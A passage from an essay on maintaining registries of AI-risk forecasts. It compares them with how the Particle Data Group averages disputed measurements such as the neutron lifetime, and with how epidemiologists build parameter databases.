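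Later in 2026, QURI went into maintenance mode. Gooen had accepted a job in AI safety at Google DeepMind, which he thought had a higher expected value than continuing at QURI. He had also felt limited by QURI's budget for computation and become more worried that advanced AI might arrive soon. QURI no longer has full-time employees, but it has enough money to keep its main software running for at least four years, including Guesstimate and a site for Squiggle, its programming language for estimates. Gooen's list of what would continue and what would close doesn't include the wiki, which he had once described as something between an official and a personal project.

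QURI is closing Metaforecast, a search engine for forecasts from many prediction sites, which stopped working some time ago. Metaforecast had imported estimates from Aird's database and turned each into a question with two answers. For instance, Ord's 1 in 6 became 0.17 for "Yes" and 0.83 for "No". The import kept Ord's caveat about precision, but it put his numbers in the same format as betting-market prices, which change daily.

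A search engine like this makes forecasts easier to find but doesn't reconcile them. The forum post *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk forecast?* reports that some combined forecasts of existential risk differ by more than a factor of ten. In one case, an outcome had a higher probability than another outcome that included it, which is impossible. The post's author wanted one standard forecast to rely on and, not finding it, trusted personal estimates more. Software could catch such contradictions if someone had recorded which outcomes include which others. A language model would be well suited to recording this, since the task requires careful reading of many definitions but no opinion about the risk.

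### Estimates on demand

The end of maintenance matters less if Gooen is right about the future of estimation. QURI once planned to build structured numerical models that other people could reuse, so that teams could work together on forecasts and score them. Progress in language models changed his mind. He argued that if they can produce good forecasts or suitable equations on request, there is little benefit in making and storing these ahead of time.

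He still thought it was worth storing insights that take a lot of work to find and are useful for many questions, such as which considerations people forget when they estimate a company's revenue, or which little-known source has the best data. A system could collect these in advance, so that when a user asks a question, it only has to fit the answer to that exact question.

This argument is strongest for conversions and simple calculations. Most people who consult a registry need a different year, unit or definition of the outcome from the one listed, and a language model can make the adjustment in seconds. The copy of Aird's sheet with yearly rates, whose formula failed on three rows, would hardly be worth making today. On-demand estimates cost a cent each, need no editor and can draw on this week's news, whereas a stored value is only as recent as its last update.

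But on-demand forecasts still need measured inputs. A language model can estimate when a 10²⁹ FLOP training run will happen only if it has the size of the largest run so far and the rate of growth, which Epoch AI had to measure. If nobody maintained those entries, on-demand forecasts would get worse too, perhaps without the user noticing.

Estimates on demand also make it harder to trace disagreements. If two forecasters each ask a language model for the same input, they may get different numbers because of chance or a slightly different prompt, and then argue about a difference that doesn't reflect their own views. Averaging several runs reduces this problem but makes shared errors worse. If most forecasters ask the same few models, they will share those models' errors, just as they would share a wrong default value, but critics will have no public row to point to.

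Cotra's inputs can be scored for accuracy only because her old spreadsheet survives. An on-demand forecast is usually lost when the conversation ends, and repeating the question later won't recover it, because developers withdraw old models and the newer model will have more information. Saving the answer with its date, the prompt, the model's name and the sources it used solves this problem. The saved answer is then a dated entry again, and Kauk's data are a good example of how to make one.

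I would therefore keep fixed entries for measurements, the exact wording of questions, and the answers that named people or models gave on a given date. A model could instead produce most of the Longterm Wiki's 0-to-100 ratings and uncited percentages when a reader asks for them. Readers would lose little, because they would get a new estimate and know it was a guess.

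## How physics and epidemiology maintain lists of disputed values

Several lists of AI-risk estimates lost their editors within a few years. Physicists have maintained a list since 1957, when Arthur Rosenfeld and Murray Gell-Mann published tables of particle masses and lifetimes. The collaboration that grew out of those tables, the Particle Data Group, publishes the *Review of Particle Physics*, the most cited publication in its field. The 2026 edition adds 3,200 measurements from 903 papers, according to *Highlights of the 2026 Edition of the Review of Particle Physics* (2026). Epidemiologists have built similar registries of the quantities in epidemic models. Sources often disagree in both fields, and both have written rules for handling this.

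### From a journal article to an entry

*The PDG Manual* (Particle Data Group, 2025) describes how a measurement gets into the review. Literature searchers scan about 30 journals. For each relevant paper, an encoder drafts an entry and decides whether to include the result in the group's average. An overseer also reads the paper and discusses the draft with the encoder until they agree. The group then asks one of the paper's authors to verify the entry, and an editor checks the technical details and recalculates the averages. Asking the author could have settled several of Aird's doubts, such as whether "200 years" in one of his sources was a typo.

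With rare exceptions, the Particle Data Group uses only results that a journal has published or accepted. Its *Introduction* (2024) gives further reasons for leaving a result out of an average: no stated error, doubtful assumptions, overlap with other results, or a clear conflict with more reliable ones. The group admits that its criterion for "more reliable" is sometimes quite subjective.

Results excluded from the average stay on the page, below the included ones, often with a note. The list for the neutron's lifetime still includes a 1980 measurement that the experimenter later withdrew. One note records that a critic questioned a 1993 result and that a reply rejected the criticism. The group eventually drops obsolete results, though, and refers readers to earlier editions for them.

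The group also labels each value by how it was obtained. "Our average" means a weighted average of selected data, while "our estimate" means a judgement based on the range of the data, without a formal statistical procedure.

The Particle Data Group (PDG) posts a new edition of its *Review of Particle Physics* online every year, and a journal publishes it in even-numbered years. The *PDG Schedule for 2026 Edition* gave encoders until 9 February to finish their entries and overseers until 2 March to approve them, with publication planned for 1 June. *Summary Tables* (Takahashi, 2026) gives 15 January as the cut-off date for data. Between editions, the group posts dated corrections on its website.

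### Averaging the neutron lifetime

A neutron outside an atomic nucleus lasts a little under 15 minutes on average before it decays into a proton, an electron and an antineutrino. Physicists measure this lifetime in two main ways. In a bottle experiment, they trap very slow neutrons and count how many are left after a while. In a beam experiment, they send neutrons through a detector and count the particles that the decays produce.

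To average N measurements, the group gives each value xᵢ a weight that depends on its stated error δxᵢ:

$$\bar x=\frac{\sum w_i x_i}{\sum w_i},\qquad \delta\bar x=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\sum w_i}},\qquad w_i=\frac{1}{(\delta x_i)^2}$$

It then checks whether the measurements disagree more than their errors allow:

$$\chi^2=\sum w_i(x_i-\bar x)^2,\qquad S=\sqrt{\frac{\chi^2}{N-1}}$$

If the stated errors are right, χ² should be close to N−1. If it is moderately larger, at least one experiment's stated error is probably too small. The group can't tell which one, so it assumes that all the errors are too small by the same factor and multiplies the error of the average by the scale factor S, leaving the average itself unchanged.

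The Particle Data Group's *n MEAN LIFE* page uses eight bottle measurements, labelled by first author and year. The table combines each measurement's statistical and systematic errors and shows how much that measurement contributes.

| Experiment | Lifetime (s) | Error (s) | Share of weight | Contribution to χ² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Musedinovic 2025 | 877.82 | 0.30 | 65% | 3.1 |
| Serebrov 2005 | 878.5 | 0.76 | 10% | 0.0 |
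| Pattie 2018 | 877.7 | 0.80 | 9% | 0.7 |
| Serebrov 2018 | 881.5 | 0.92 | 7% | 11.7 |
| Arzumanov 2015 | 880.2 | 1.20 | 4% | 2.4 |
| Pichlmaier 2010 | 880.7 | 1.77 | 2% | 1.8 |
| Ezhov 2018 | 878.3 | 1.89 | 2% | 0.0 |
| Steyerl 2012 | 882.5 | 2.05 | 1% | 4.1 |

The weighted average is 878.35 seconds, with an error of 0.24. The contributions to χ² add up to 23.8, where 7 would be normal, so

$$S=\sqrt{\frac{23.8}{7}}\approx 1.8,\qquad 0.24\times 1.8\approx 0.4$$

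The Particle Data Group publishes a neutron lifetime of 878.3 ± 0.4 seconds. About half of the χ² comes from one experiment, Serebrov 2018. Without it, the scale factor S, by which the group enlarges the uncertainty when measurements disagree, would be about 1.4.

The group excludes superseded entries from its average to avoid counting the same data twice. Musedinovic 2025, the most precise result, combines new data with data the same experiment published in 2021. If the group had included both papers, the average would have fallen to 878.2 seconds, and its error before scaling would have shrunk from 0.24 to 0.20 with no new information. The 2021 result is still on the page, with a note that the new one supersedes it.

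### What the group does with the beam result

The most precise beam experiment on the list, from 2013, counted protons and measured a neutron lifetime of 887.7 ± 2.2 seconds, more than nine seconds longer than the bottle average. *Big Bang For Your Helium Buck* (2026) combines the proton-counting experiments into 888.45 ± 1.65 seconds and puts the disagreement at six standard deviations, far too large to be due to chance.

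The group leaves the beam result out of its average. It discloses this above the table, cites a 2018 paper on the disagreement, and gives the average with the beam result included. It doesn't explain there why it trusts the bottle measurements more, but a reader who disagrees has what they need to calculate another average.

The average that includes the beam result, 878.6 ± 0.6 seconds (S = 2.2), is probably out of date. The previous year's edition (Navas 2025) gives the same numbers, and they fit that year's inputs. With the 2026 inputs, the average is closer to 878.5 seconds.

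S is harder to update because the group calculates it only from experiments whose errors are below a cutoff of 3√N times the unscaled error of the average. With the beam result included, the cutoff is now 2.15 seconds. The beam result's error before rounding is 2.25 seconds, so strictly applying the rule would exclude the most discrepant measurement and leave S at about 1.9. Without the cutoff, S would be 2.3. Even in a registry with a full-time editor, a number in the text can be left outdated when the table below it changes.

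Scaling would also be a poor way to settle the conflict. If two measurements have equal errors σ and differ by Δ, the error of their average after scaling is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt 2}\times\frac{\Delta}{\sqrt 2\,\sigma}=\frac{\Delta}{2}$$

Combining two equally precise results of 878 and 888 seconds would give 883 ± 5 seconds. That range covers both results, but neither method supports a lifetime of 883 seconds.

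The two methods may not measure the same quantity. A bottle experiment detects every neutron that disappears, while a proton-counting experiment detects only decays that produce a proton. If about 1% of neutrons disappeared in some unknown way that produces no proton, both results could be right. However, *Improved measurements of neutron lifetime with cold neutron beam at J-PARC* (2024) reports a beam measurement of 877.2 seconds, which agrees with the bottle experiments. That experiment counted electrons, which an invisible decay wouldn't produce either, so its result suggests the proton-counting experiments missed some protons. Its error of about 4 seconds is too large to settle the question. The group's list doesn't include this result, perhaps because of the rule against unpublished work.

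### Epidemic parameters and the people they describe

Many epidemiological parameters vary with population and time, unlike the neutron lifetime, which should be the same everywhere. Suppose each person infected with a virus passes it to three others on average when nobody is immune, and to 1.5 when half the population is immune. Both values are correct, but their average would fit neither population. An epidemic registry therefore has to record the population and date with every value.

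The Pathogen Epidemiology Review Group builds its database by reviewing the literature on one pathogen at a time. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of Zika virus epidemiology* began with a database search that found 27,491 studies. After removing duplicates and screening titles and abstracts, the reviewers read 1,343 papers in full and kept 574, which supplied 1,334 parameter estimates. A systematic search follows written criteria so that another team can repeat it and reviewers can't just pick the studies they already know.

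*Marburg Virus Disease outbreaks, mathematical models, and disease parameters* describes the procedure in more detail. Two reviewers independently decided whether each paper qualified and settled disagreements by discussion. Thirteen reviewers then copied out each parameter's value, uncertainty range, distribution and context, generally with one reviewer per paper.

Double extraction, in which two people copy the data from the same paper and compare their entries, is safer but takes twice the work. If each person miscopied 2% of the Zika estimates (a figure invented for illustration), single extraction would leave about 27 errors. If their mistakes were independent, they would both miscopy the same estimate less than once on average, so comparing their entries would reveal nearly all the errors. A confusing sentence in a paper could still mislead both of them. Extracting only a random sample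 twice takes less work and gives an estimate of the error rate.

The Marburg reviewers also answered seven questions about the quality of each paper's methods, assumptions and data. The Zika team's main analysis uses only the 969 estimates from papers that scored at least 50% for quality. A supplement repeats the analysis with all the papers, so readers can check whether the weaker ones change the results.

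A modeller can get the data through epireview, a free package for the programming language R. To forecast a Zika outbreak, the modeller would select the parameter, narrow the results to populations and dates like those in the forecast, and check the original papers. The modeller should also note the package version, which was 1.4.5 for the Zika review, because a later version may contain different values. The modeller still has to judge whether a study from another country is similar enough to use.

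BioNumbers, the biology database that partly inspired Linch's list, has a simpler rule: every number must come with a reference and the method used to obtain it. That rule alone would exclude most of the Longterm Wiki's uncited percentages.

### Averaging judgements

The Particle Data Group's formulas work badly for opinions about AI risk. They generally assume that measurements are uncorrelated, although the group makes corrections when experiments share a known source of error. Forecasters, as Aird warned, have often seen each other's numbers. If N people have equal errors σ, and the errors of each pair have a correlation of ρ, then on average

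$$\frac{\chi^2}{N-1}=1-\rho$$

If ten people's estimates each have an error of 5 percentage points and the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the group's formula gives the average an error of 1.6 points. By the formula for correlated estimates in the previous section, these ten people count as fewer than two independent ones, so the true error is 3.7 points. The scale factor S doesn't help, because people who influence each other agree too closely, and the group leaves the error unchanged when χ² is below N−1.

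Weighting forecasts by their stated errors is also a problem. A physicist has to justify a small error, usually by collecting more data or controlling the experiment better, but a forecaster can state one just because they feel sure. If one forecaster says 10%, give or take 1 point, and another says 20%, give or take 5, the first gets 25 times the weight and the average is 10.4%. Most of the entries in Aird's database have no stated error, so they couldn't be averaged this way.

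Scaling the error doesn't help either when estimates are of different quantities, as with the conflicting rates of algorithmic progress, because it only widens the error around an average that describes none of those quantities.

For some short-lived particles, different ways of analysing the same data give different masses, so the Particle Data Group often publishes a range instead of calculating an average. It may also decline to use an average when χ² is very large, meaning that the measurements disagree by far more than their stated errors would explain. A registry of AI-risk estimates could do the same with the forecasts of sceptics and concerned experts, because widening the error bars would not reconcile them.

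### Rules that need no statistics

Dated editions work for any kind of entry. Zyla (2020) gives a neutron lifetime of 879.6 ± 0.8 seconds with the beam result included, and readers can still look up which experiments that value was based on. METR's time horizons changed several times in 2026, too often for annual editions, but METR could post new values as they arrive and publish a fixed copy every few months for modellers to cite.

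The Particle Data Group also names the people responsible for each part of the list and marks whom to contact. This lets readers report mistakes and see who made a disputed choice. Named reviewers can still share a bias, so a registry of AI-risk estimates should choose reviewers who disagree about the risk.

A list can also keep excluded entries visible even if its estimates aren't independent, as Aird did with his tab of unused sources. Keeping them visible matters more for opinions than for measurements, because people agree less about what counts as a good reason to exclude an opinion.

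A list of AI-risk estimates would need a different rule on unpublished results, because many estimates first appear in blog posts or interviews and some never reach a journal. An editor could accept these if their exact wording and date are public. That condition would still exclude the 22% that AI Impacts took from a private conversation.

### Staff, money and successors

The 2024 edition of the *Review of Particle Physics* had 240 authors from 173 institutions. Most are volunteers who each look after one review article or one part of the list. At Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a full-time editor and a small support staff work with scientists who typically spend half their time on the review. *The Review of Particle Physics (2026)* lists funding from the US Department of Energy, CERN and public research bodies in Japan and Italy. The contributors' own institutes pay for their work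 on the review.

Volunteers for the *Review* also become authors of a publication that physicists cite thousands of times per edition, which probably makes recruitment easier. Someone who updates someone else's spreadsheet of AI-risk estimates gets much less credit. An institution could give contributors more credit by publishing each edition of its list as a paper with the reviewers as authors.

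The group also plans for departures. Authors who intend to leave should give at least three months' notice before the next round of work so that the group can find a replacement. The group can also dismiss authors who repeatedly miss deadlines. Aird's database had only an open invitation for someone to take over.

A registry for AI risk would need far fewer than 240 people. At half an hour per row, one person could check the main tab of Aird's database, as it stood in May 2020, in less than a week each year. Finding new estimates and asking forecasters to verify their entries would take longer, but a part-time editor could probably do all of it.
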